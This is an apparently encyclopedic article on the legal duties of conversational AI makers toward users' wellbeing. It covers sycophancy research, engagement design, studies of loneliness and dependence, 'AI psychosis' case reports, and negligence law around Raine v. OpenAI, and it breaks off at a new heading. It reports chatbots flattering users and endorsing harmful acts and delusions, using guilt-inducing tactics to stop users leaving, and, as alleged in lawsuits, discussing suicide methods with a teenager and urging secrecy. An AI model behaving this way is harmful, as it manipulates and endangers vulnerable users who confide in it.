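# Duties of care and safeguards for conversational AI products that affect users' wellbeing

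## What these products are and how the law can reach them

A conversational AI product is a consumer service that lets people hold open-ended conversations with an AI system. Some companies market theirs as assistants, of which OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known. Others, such as Replika and Character.ai, sell companions that take the role of a friend, a partner or a fictional character. The two categories overlap more in use than in advertising, because many people also confide in assistants. Since 2024, families have blamed these products for suicides, and users have blamed them for delusions and emotional dependence. American courts, regulators and legislatures have begun to work out what the makers owe their users.

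### Behind the chat window

The core of the product is a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of writing to produce text piece by piece. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns such a model into a chatbot. Engineers first train it on example answers that people or older models wrote. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds of reply more likely.

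The operator of a chatbot is the person or company that makes it available. Operators add a system prompt to the underlying model, so users never deal with the model alone. This prompt is a set of written instructions that gives the chatbot its name, tone and limits, and changing it can change the chatbot's manner overnight. In April 2025, after an update made ChatGPT overly flattering, OpenAI's staff edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night. That removed much of the problem before they began to restore the older model.

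A model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. The operator's software stores past chats, or a summary of them, and adds the relevant parts to the model's input along with the user's new message. The chatbot can then ask, for example, how the user's job interview went on Tuesday. California's newest chatbot statute, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), calls this feature persistent conversational memory and defines it as the "incorporation of prior conversations for use in future conversations". The definition excludes information that a service needs to keep a child safe, identify a user or preserve settings.

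Operators can also start the contact themselves, with push notifications that bring people back to the app when they are doing something else.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. A model may abandon a correct answer because the user objected, echo the user's politics, or assure someone who behaved badly that they did nothing wrong. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, which it defines as validation where the situation called for correction, qualification or resistance. The study comes from Meta, which runs its own chatbots.

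Training a chatbot on people's approval tends to make it sycophantic. Raters see two replies and pick the one they prefer. From many such choices, engineers fit a reward model, a second program that scores replies so that the gap between two scores predicts how often raters will prefer one to the other. Training then pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring replies. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of this process, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In that version, training reweights every possible reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β measures how hard the training pushes. If replies that endorse a false belief tend to score higher than replies that correct it, endorsement becomes more common.

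Training can amplify a small bias in raters' choices, as an invented example shows. Suppose raters pick the agreeing reply 55 times in 100, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.2 under the standard formula. Suppose also that the model agreed with the false belief half the time before this training, and that all agreeing replies share one score and all correcting replies another. With β at 5, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of about 2.7, so the model agrees 73% of the time. With β at 10, it agrees 88% of the time. The effect is smaller if the model almost never agreed before, because training then has few agreeing replies to promote.

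OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o looks like a case of this. The update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. The new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Users in small trials had liked it, and OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the episode doesn't show how much the clicks alone contributed.

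There is also evidence that training on human approval is not the main cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models at each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After learning from example answers but before any training on preferences, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human ratings and found only a weak preference for agreement. Raters chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margin was often widest where agreement was appropriate.

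These results weaken but don't refute the simple account that training on people's ratings makes models sycophantic. The mechanism in Shapira and colleagues' paper needs only a weak preference for sycophantic answers, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained no model on the ratings and so cannot say what effect those ratings would have had. Many of the example answers used to train the models that Yang and colleagues studied came from larger commercial models that had themselves gone through preference training, so some of the sycophancy may have come from those larger models. The dispute may matter less to a court than to an engineer, because the developer chooses both the example answers and the ratings.

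Memory can make a model more likely to agree with users inappropriately, even after training is over. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, then asked five models for personal advice with and without that history. Profiles drawn from the students' chats were associated with a 45% increase in over-agreeable advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro and no significant change from GPT 5.1. The effect is common, but a company can apparently build a model that mostly avoids it.

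### Engagement design

Engagement design covers the product choices that affect how long and how often people use a service, including memory, notifications, the chatbot's tone and what happens when the user tries to leave. It overlaps with sycophancy, but a midnight notification can draw someone back without flattering them, and a model can become sycophantic even when no one at the company was trying to make sessions longer.

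Goodbyes are the best-documented example. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular companion apps by having a language model pose as a user and say goodbye 1,200 times. In 37% of cases, the app replied with an emotional tactic to delay the exit, such as trying to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon or hinting at a secret. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, driven by curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

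Many of these apps make money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, which gives companies a clear commercial motive to use these tactics. But in the experiments, the same tactics also made people more inclined to quit the app for good and to think the company was legally liable.

### The first message and the two-hundredth

Suppose a man writes to a chatbot that his sister missed his birthday dinner and he feels she doesn't care about him. The chatbot replies, "That sounds painful. It makes sense that you feel hurt." A good friend might write the same, and nothing in the reply is false.

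A man returns to a chatbot most nights. By the two-hundredth message he has concluded that his sister turned the whole family against him, and he writes that he is going to stop answering their calls. The chatbot replies, "That makes sense. You're protecting yourself." Its tone is the same as before, but it is now endorsing a doubtful theory about other people and a decision that depends on that theory. Its memory also contains two hundred messages of sympathy, which function as if they were evidence. By now he may be talking to no one else.

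A rater who saw only one of those replies might well have approved of it. OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the GPT-4o episode, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Real conversations have gone much further than the invented one. Jain and colleagues cite a ChatGPT user who, over 300 hours, came to believe that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and was a real-life superhero.

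### Four kinds of legal response

People who suffer harm, or the families of those who die, can sue the company. The usual remedy is money, sometimes with a court order to change the product. These suits need no new legislation because lawyers are trying existing types of claim against a new kind of defendant. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that brings such cases, announced three suits against OpenAI in October 2026. Their claims include product liability (the product was defective), negligence (the company took too little care), invasion of privacy and wrongful death, according to Gibson's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). Plaintiffs often challenge the chatbot's design as well as individual replies. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a suit in which a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death.

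In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can enforce consumer protection law. The Commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and the attorneys general enforce similar state statutes. They look at how a company treated its customers at large, such as whether it advertised a chatbot as safe for teenagers when it had reason to think otherwise. They usually act once a product is on the market, but they can do so before anyone has died. They can seek an order that stops the practice and, depending on the statute, civil penalties or refunds. Florida has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to CBS News.

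Legislatures can impose specific duties that apply before anyone is harmed. By late August 2026, Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, had counted enacted chatbot laws in fifteen states. The common requirements, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), are a reminder that the user is talking to an AI and a procedure for users who mention suicide. California goes further with SB 1119, or Adam's Law. From July 2027, operators that admit under-18s must switch off push notifications and persistent conversational memory by default (with some leeway on memory for those aged sixteen and over), and must take reasonable measures against flattery out of proportion to the context. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Some statutes also give injured people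 a private right of action, which lets them sue. Adam's Law has one for children who suffer actual harm, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points to others in Washington and Oregon. The duties in Adam's Law add to those under other laws, so operators cannot use it to avoid their other obligations.

Finally, a statute can require operators to be audited. Under Adam's Law, an independent auditor, whom the operator pays but may not influence, checks whether the company meets its duties towards children. The first audit is due by January 2029, or before the operator's first public release if that is later, and another follows every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. The auditor can look for faults before anyone is harmed, but cannot fine the company or compensate a family. The lead auditor signs a report under penalty of perjury,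 and the operator must send a summary of it to the state's attorney general and publish a shorter summary. The attorney general can demand the full report with good cause and use it to enforce the law, so the audit's effect depends largely on whether that office reads the summary and requests the report.

### Main events, 2024 to December 2026

- **October 2024:** Megan Garcia sues Character.AI over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son.
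- **April 2025:** OpenAI releases a sycophantic update to GPT-4o and withdraws it within days.
- **August 2025:** The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at sixteen, sue OpenAI.
- **13 October 2025:** California's governor approves the state's first companion chatbot law, LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025).
- **1 January 2026:** That law, SB 243, takes effect, as Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, note.
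- **10 September 2026:** California's governor signs Adam's Law, with most duties to start in July 2027.
- **16 October 2026:** Tech Justice Law announces its three new suits against OpenAI.
- **1 December 2026:** The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) puts the number of coordinated suits against OpenAI at 33.

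## The evidence that chatbots harm or help users' wellbeing

People who argue about chatbots in public tend to merge three claims: that chatbots validate people too much, that heavy users are unhappier than light users, and that chatbots make people unhappier. To check the first claim, researchers can compare chatbots' replies with what humans say to the same questions. A survey can show that heavy users are unhappier, but not that chatbots are the cause, because unhappy people may use chatbots more to begin with. Researchers usually test for cause with a randomised trial, in which chance decides who uses which chatbot. The groups then start out alike on average, so a later difference between them probably comes from the chatbot.

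Unhappy people seem more likely to turn to chatbots. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had used it for emotional support or other mental health help. Among those in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. A survey of people who confide in chatbots would therefore find a lot of distress even if chatbots had no effect on anyone.

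### Validation and what it does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on a total of 11,587 prompts in which users asked for advice or described things they had done or planned to do. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than humans did. Some of the prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. In 2,000 cases where readers had blamed the writer, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. When the user described a harmful or dishonest act, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work, the models endorsed it 47% of the time.

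These rates leave out replies that took no clear position. Most replies to everyday advice questions were left out for this reason, and the median model gave 885 countable replies to 3,027 questions. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a preprint of the same work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern when they also counted the vaguer replies. For the Reddit posts, they made the models answer with only a verdict, which is not how people get advice from a chatbot. They ran these tests between March and August 2025, so the rates may not hold for current models.

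The team also had 800 Americans recall a real conflict and discuss it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Afterwards, people with the agreeing chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. In two further experiments, 1,605 people read a reply to an imagined conflict, and the effects were larger. Telling some of them that the reply came from a human rather than an AI made no detectable difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. This casts doubt on laws that rely on reminding users that they are talking to a machine.

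According to the preprint, the researchers told the disagreeing chatbot in the live experiment to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore compared a chatbot that takes the user's side with one that condemns the user, and some of the difference in results may come from the condemnation.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) instead compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. One of their studies had 1,099 participants. After a single conversation about a conflict, those who used the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who used the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing that person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, but the result suggests that validation alone may have less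 effect than the earlier experiments imply.

The main trial randomly gave 1,364 American adults a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it in 12 sessions. At the end, people with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for the neutral version, a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, which researchers conventionally call small. The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and their mood was no worse. Their standard of comparison seems to have changed, because they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. They had also become nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for advice as to ask friends and family.

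This result warrants caution, partly because the researchers had preregistered social satisfaction only as an exploratory measure. Of their four main outcomes, only where people wanted to go for advice showed an effect. The other three (feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and an inflated view of oneself) did not. The researchers also chose topics where uncritical agreement could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. However, the effects on the main outcomes were no stronger in people with weak social ties, which counts against the idea that only isolated users are at risk.

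The problem is harder to fix because people like being agreed with. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to carry on with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful. Most people who would benefit from a blunter chatbot probably wouldn't choose one from a settings menu. Agreement can also strengthen beliefs about matters of fact. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* found that when an AI tailored its information to people's hypotheses, people grew more confident in those hypotheses without getting any closer to the truth.

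### Heavy use and lower wellbeing

The most cited study of heavy use is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In it, 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. People who spent longer with it each day finished the trial lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. The coefficient for daily time was 0.03 on a 1-to-4 loneliness scale and 0.10 on a 1-to-5 dependence scale.

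This result is correlational, even though the study was a randomised trial, because participants chose how long to talk. Someone might well talk for longer during a lonely month. The trial randomly assigned only whether people used text or one of two voices, and whether they talked about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether participants would have been better off without ChatGPT. Even the heavy users did not talk for very long. The average was 5.3 minutes a day and the maximum was under 28.

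The randomized comparisons gave smaller and less alarming results. Controlling for time spent, both voices left people slightly less lonely than text did. The more expressive voice was also associated with less dependence than text, the opposite of what a critic of humanlike design might expect. However, the advantages of voice faded among heavy users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but less dependent.

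Companion apps attract longer and more intimate use. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI and read chat histories from 237 of them. Users who named companionship as their main reason for using the app reported lower wellbeing (coefficient −0.48, 95% CI −0.70 to −0.25). The link was stronger among those who used the app intensively or confided in it a lot. But the reason for using a companion seems to matter more than the amount of use, since across the whole sample, more intensive users reported higher wellbeing.

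The survey measured people only once, and those with fewer friends were more likely to use the chatbot for companionship, so low wellbeing could have come first. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, followed Character.AI users for about a year. How much people used the app at the start had no direct link with their wellbeing a year later. There was a small indirect link (0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations) because people who began as intensive users tended to remain so, and those still using the app intensively a year later had lower wellbeing. Most of that difference was associated with spending less time with other people in person.

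That result could mean that chatbots displace human company, but it could also mean that people who become depressed and stop going out then turn to chatbots. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later wellbeing in the same follow-up survey. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants completed that survey.

### How companies can lengthen conversations

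There is good evidence that companies can make people use chatbots more heavily, which matters if heavy use turns out to be harmful. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment by the companion company Chai Research on its own customers. The researchers trained a reward model on the company's chat records. In the simplest version, a reply counted as good if the user wrote back. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message and sent the one with the highest score. In live tests on groups of at least 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised the share of users who came back by more than 30%.

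The model was small and is now very old, but modern operators have everything they need to use the same method. The paper's measures of success were conversation length, requests for a new reply, star ratings and retention. None of these measured users' wellbeing. The experiment therefore shows that a company can deliberately get people to use its chatbot for longer, but not whether anyone was worse off as a result.

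The evidence on manipulative replies to goodbyes, which De Freitas and colleagues documented, has similar limits. Their experiments measured activity after the goodbye rather than loneliness or dependence. The simulated users in their test of the apps said goodbye after only four exchanges, so the 37% rate of manipulative replies may not hold for someone who has used an app for months. In three sets of real conversations, only 12% to 23% contained a goodbye, but the share rose with the length of the conversation. This makes the tactic more worrying, because the people who give an app the chance to use it are disproportionately those who are already most involved.

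### Do chatbots make people worse off?

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran the largest of the month-long trials described here. They altered the internal workings of an open model to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed feelings and tried to befriend the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Warm and cold versions left people with the same emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations) and nearly the same social health (a difference of 0.04, which could easily be due to chance).

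The warm versions made people more attached. Sadness at the end of conversations and the intention to seek AI companionship in future were each six points higher on a 100-point scale. Over time, however, the warm versions' lead in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points to 4. The researchers classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a statistical pattern that they treat as an early sign of dependency, not a diagnosis of addiction. They estimate one extra case for every 23 people who used a warm version rather than a cold one, and one for every 11 if the conversations were also about personal matters. Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the researchers judged the typical 2025 model to be fairly close to that level.

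Two other results are relevant to what lawmakers have chosen to regulate. The researchers also randomly assigned some participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, and memory had no effect on emotional or social health. Adam's Law, which will require memory to be off by default for children, therefore needs a different justification, such as the evidence that memory makes models more sycophantic. People who discussed their feelings for a month had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics. But they did about as well as a separate group who had used the chatbot only once, so the researchers suggest that emotional conversations were a missed opportunity rather than harmful.

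*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This tempers claims that AI companions are addictive, but a trial of this size could easily miss an effect as small as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found.

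All of these trials are also poor at detecting rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,000 participants would most likely include no one who was harmed, while a service with 800 million users would seriously harm 80,000 people.

### Relief from loneliness

AI companions seem to make people feel less lonely at the time. De Freitas and colleagues report from their own earlier research that talking to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week relieved loneliness, largely because users felt heard. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) summarises a wider literature as finding that companions can ease loneliness in the moment, especially for isolated people, but that heavy and dependent use can crowd out human contact and make loneliness worse. Fang and colleagues cite research suggesting that chatbots may help prevent suicide.

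This needn't contradict the month-long trials, because a chatbot can improve someone's mood for an evening without leaving them better off a month later. Kirk and colleagues found that the warm versions lifted people's mood straight after a conversation, by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale compared with the cold ones, but that this benefit shrank over the weeks. Evidence from outside the laboratory is also mixed. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes a study in which users of companion chatbots reported emotional support and a chance to rehearse social situations. But when the researchers compared these users with other people, without random assignment, they found that several kinds of distressed language had increased among the users.

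If a regulator switches these products off, people with nobody to talk to may lose real comfort, even if that comfort is brief.

### A million users a week

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the percentage of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious trouble in a given week, but not the number. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the service's weekly users at more than 800 million, a figure that can be used to convert the percentages into numbers of people.

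| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so nobody should add them up.

The table doesn't show how many people ChatGPT has harmed. In any group of 800 million people, many will be suicidal or psychotic in a given week whatever software they use. To find out whether ChatGPT adds to their number, we would need the rate among similar people who don't use it, which OpenAI doesn't give. The attachment figure is a little different, since nobody can be attached to ChatGPT without using it, but it doesn't show whether those people were already lonely or became lonely after they started using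 it.

Detection is also uncertain. OpenAI warns that catching a useful share of rare cases means accepting some false alarms. If its system wrongly flagged one in 2,000 users who had no symptoms of psychosis or mania (an invented rate), it would produce about 400,000 false alarms a week, not far below the published total. The system will also miss people who hide what they are going through.

The figures show that OpenAI has known since at least October 2025 that very large numbers of people in crisis write to its product. The company also had a way to measure how the product responds. Clinicians who compared answers to difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. This shows that the quality of the replies depends partly on the company's choices, though OpenAI did not report whether users fared any better as a result. The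 clinicians agreed on what counted as a desirable answer only 71% to 77% of the time.

### Reports of delusions

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations, and "AI psychosis" is a loose name for cases where a chatbot seems to have brought it on or made it worse. Most of the detailed evidence comes from reports on individual patients. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Drugs had set off the episode. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. When she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also arrived at hospital with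 a fever and fluctuating confusion after a week without sleep, and doctors investigated physical causes at length.

In both cases, the illness has another possible explanation, but the chat logs make the chatbot's contribution hard to dismiss. Collections of cases provide less evidence than their length suggests. For example, the review *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* includes an expert commentary and another review article among its numbered cases.

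Hospital records give a better idea of scale. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of a large academic medical centre for psychotic episodes involving conversational AI. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that such cases were rare and that 61% of them involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. That figure could mean that chatbots trigger psychosis in healthy people, or equally that people in the early stages of psychosis, who don't yet recognise what is happening to them, are the most likely to believe a chatbot that agrees with them. Records contain only what patients mention and clinicians write down, so the true number of cases may be higher.

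There is less doubt that chatbots reinforce delusions that are already present. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports on an analysis of chat logs in which chatbots frequently reinforced users' delusions, including dangerous ones. The logs came from users who had become delusional, so they can't show how often this happens among users in general. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) suggests a provisional mechanism that fits most of the evidence, in which a vulnerable person uses a chatbot intensively and it both agrees with them and makes things up.

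### What a company can now foresee

In law, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable company in the operator's position would have anticipated that kind of harm. The harm doesn't have to be common, and nobody has to have measured its average effect on the population. Foreseeability also depends on the evidence available at the time, and a company that released a chatbot in 2023 had much less evidence than one that releases a chatbot in December 2026.

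Operators can now foresee that some of their users will be suicidal and will tell the chatbot so, because OpenAI has published figures on how many of its users do. They can also foresee that a sycophantic chatbot will strengthen some users' delusions, and that some people will become attached to a warm one and stay attached after they stop enjoying it. They should expect a chatbot that always takes the user's side to make some people more certain they are right in a quarrel and slower to apologise, although the size of that effect is uncertain. Operators that train a chatbot to prolong conversations should also expect people to stay longer.

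Whether ordinary use makes adults lonelier or unhappier is still in dispute. The trials lasted a month at most and found small effects or none, and the year-long study can't separate cause from consequence. Nobody has shown that a chatbot can produce psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or whether chatbots on balance cause more suicides than they prevent. (Whether one caused a particular death is a separate question, which a court has to answer from the facts of that case.)

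The largest gap in the evidence concerns children. The main trials and the Character.AI survey recruited adults, and in several of them the average age was in the late thirties. Lawmakers have written their strictest rules for teenagers, who may be more easily influenced, but for now they have to rely on case reports, lawsuits and inference from studies of adults.

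## Duty of care in negligence: foreseeable harm, reasonable precaution and causation

The law of negligence compensates people for injuries that others carelessly cause. A claimant has to establish four things. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. The defendant must have breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person or company would have. The breach must have caused the injury, and the injury must be of a kind that the law compensates, which lawyers call damage. If any of these is missing, the claim fails, so a company isn't liable for a harm just because it could foresee it.

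Negligence law comes mostly from judges' decisions and varies from state to state. California's law matters most for chatbots because OpenAI is based there and many of the private suits are in the state's courts.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated cases

Adam Raine, a Californian high school student, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged sixteen. His parents' *First Amended Complaint*, prepared by their lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, and that it discussed suicide methods with him, offered to draft a note, and urged him to keep his plans from his family. No court has tested these allegations. Two of the seven counts are for negligence, one over the design of ChatGPT and the other over a failure to warn of its dangers.

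OpenAI called Adam Raine's death a tragedy but denied responsibility. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis lines and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said that Adam had told ChatGPT that people around him ignored his cries for help. PC Gamer reports that OpenAI also accused the family of quoting the chats selectively. The company gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't check either side's selection.

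Fortune (2025) reported that seven more suits were filed in November 2025 on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The new plaintiffs asked for coordination, in which one judge manages similar cases from different counties. OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted it on 3 February 2026 for twelve cases, including *Raine* (*Order Re*, 2026). They make up Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. He also paused the cases until a trial judge took over, so OpenAI could not challenge the legal basis of the complaints in the meantime.

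Five of the first eight cases concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The proceeding has since grown, and in August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) describes four more suits whose lawyers expect them to join the proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old from Lebanon, whose father spoke to the public broadcaster KQED for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

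By early December 2026, there was apparently still no public ruling on whether the negligence claims are legally sound, and no trial date. A federal court could rule first. Daily Journal (2026) reports that in April Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt a federal suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. That suit concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to his death, while a separate state suit concerns its possible role in his mother's.

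### Whether the operator owes a duty

Judges decide whether a duty exists for a whole category of conduct, rather than for an individual case. In California, the general rule is that everyone must take ordinary care not to injure others. In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), the state's Supreme Court listed considerations that can justify an exception, including how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the conduct was connected to the injury, how blameworthy the conduct was, and what burden a duty would place on defendants and the community.

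The law has long treated failing to help differently from causing harm. A passer-by who could save a drowning stranger usually has no legal duty to try. Whether OpenAI owed Adam a duty therefore depends heavily on how a court describes what it did. If ChatGPT's replies made Adam's situation more dangerous, the ordinary duty of care should apply. If he was already in danger and OpenAI merely failed to rescue him, his parents need to show a special reason why it had to act.

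OpenAI can point to cases where courts refused to impose a duty on sellers of information or entertainment. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people fell critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California court rejected a claim by the parents of a nineteen-year-old who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne. But the court stressed that Osbourne had recorded his songs years earlier and had no live interaction with particular listeners. That reasoning is awkward for OpenAI because ChatGPT writes each reply for one person, in response to what that person has just told it.

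Knowledge of a specific danger strengthens the case for a duty. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later did so. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The Raines allege that OpenAI also had warnings. According to Tech Policy Press's summary of their complaint, the company's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence.

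An automated flag is much weaker evidence than a therapist's judgement, and perhaps no employee saw these flags. But a company that builds a system to detect suicidal users will struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen having such users.

Two sets of suits over mass shootings show why detection matters. In a Florida case, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman at Florida State University planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It is harder to argue that the company could not have known about the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Families there allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but didn't tell the authorities, Michigan Public (2026) reports.

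One objection is that a duty that arises only when a company detects a risk to users would give companies a reason not to look. A court can reduce that incentive by asking what a reasonable company would have looked for.

Emotional support can also create a duty. Someone who undertakes to help another person generally has to do so with reasonable care, especially if that person relies on the help and stops looking for it elsewhere. California's courts also recognise special relationships, in which one party depends for protection on another who has some control over the danger. The Raines allege that ChatGPT became Adam's "closest confidant" and drew him away from his family.

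The best precedent against them is *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Church counsellors knew that a young man was suicidal, and his parents argued that the counsellors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The California Supreme Court found no such duty. It distinguished the counsellors from hospitals and psychiatrists, who do have to take care to prevent suicides, and worried that liability would discourage people from offering counsel. OpenAI can argue that a general-purpose chatbot is even less like a psychiatrist than a pastor is, and that liability would push the company to turn lonely people away.

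However, *Nally* was mainly about a failure to refer someone, and the Raines complain chiefly about what ChatGPT told their son. A court could hold that OpenAI must take reasonable care over its chatbot's replies without holding that it must call parents or the police. The duty over replies follows fairly naturally from the ordinary rule, but a duty to call someone would require a court to extend *Tarasoff* from a profession with patients to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

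### The cost of a precaution

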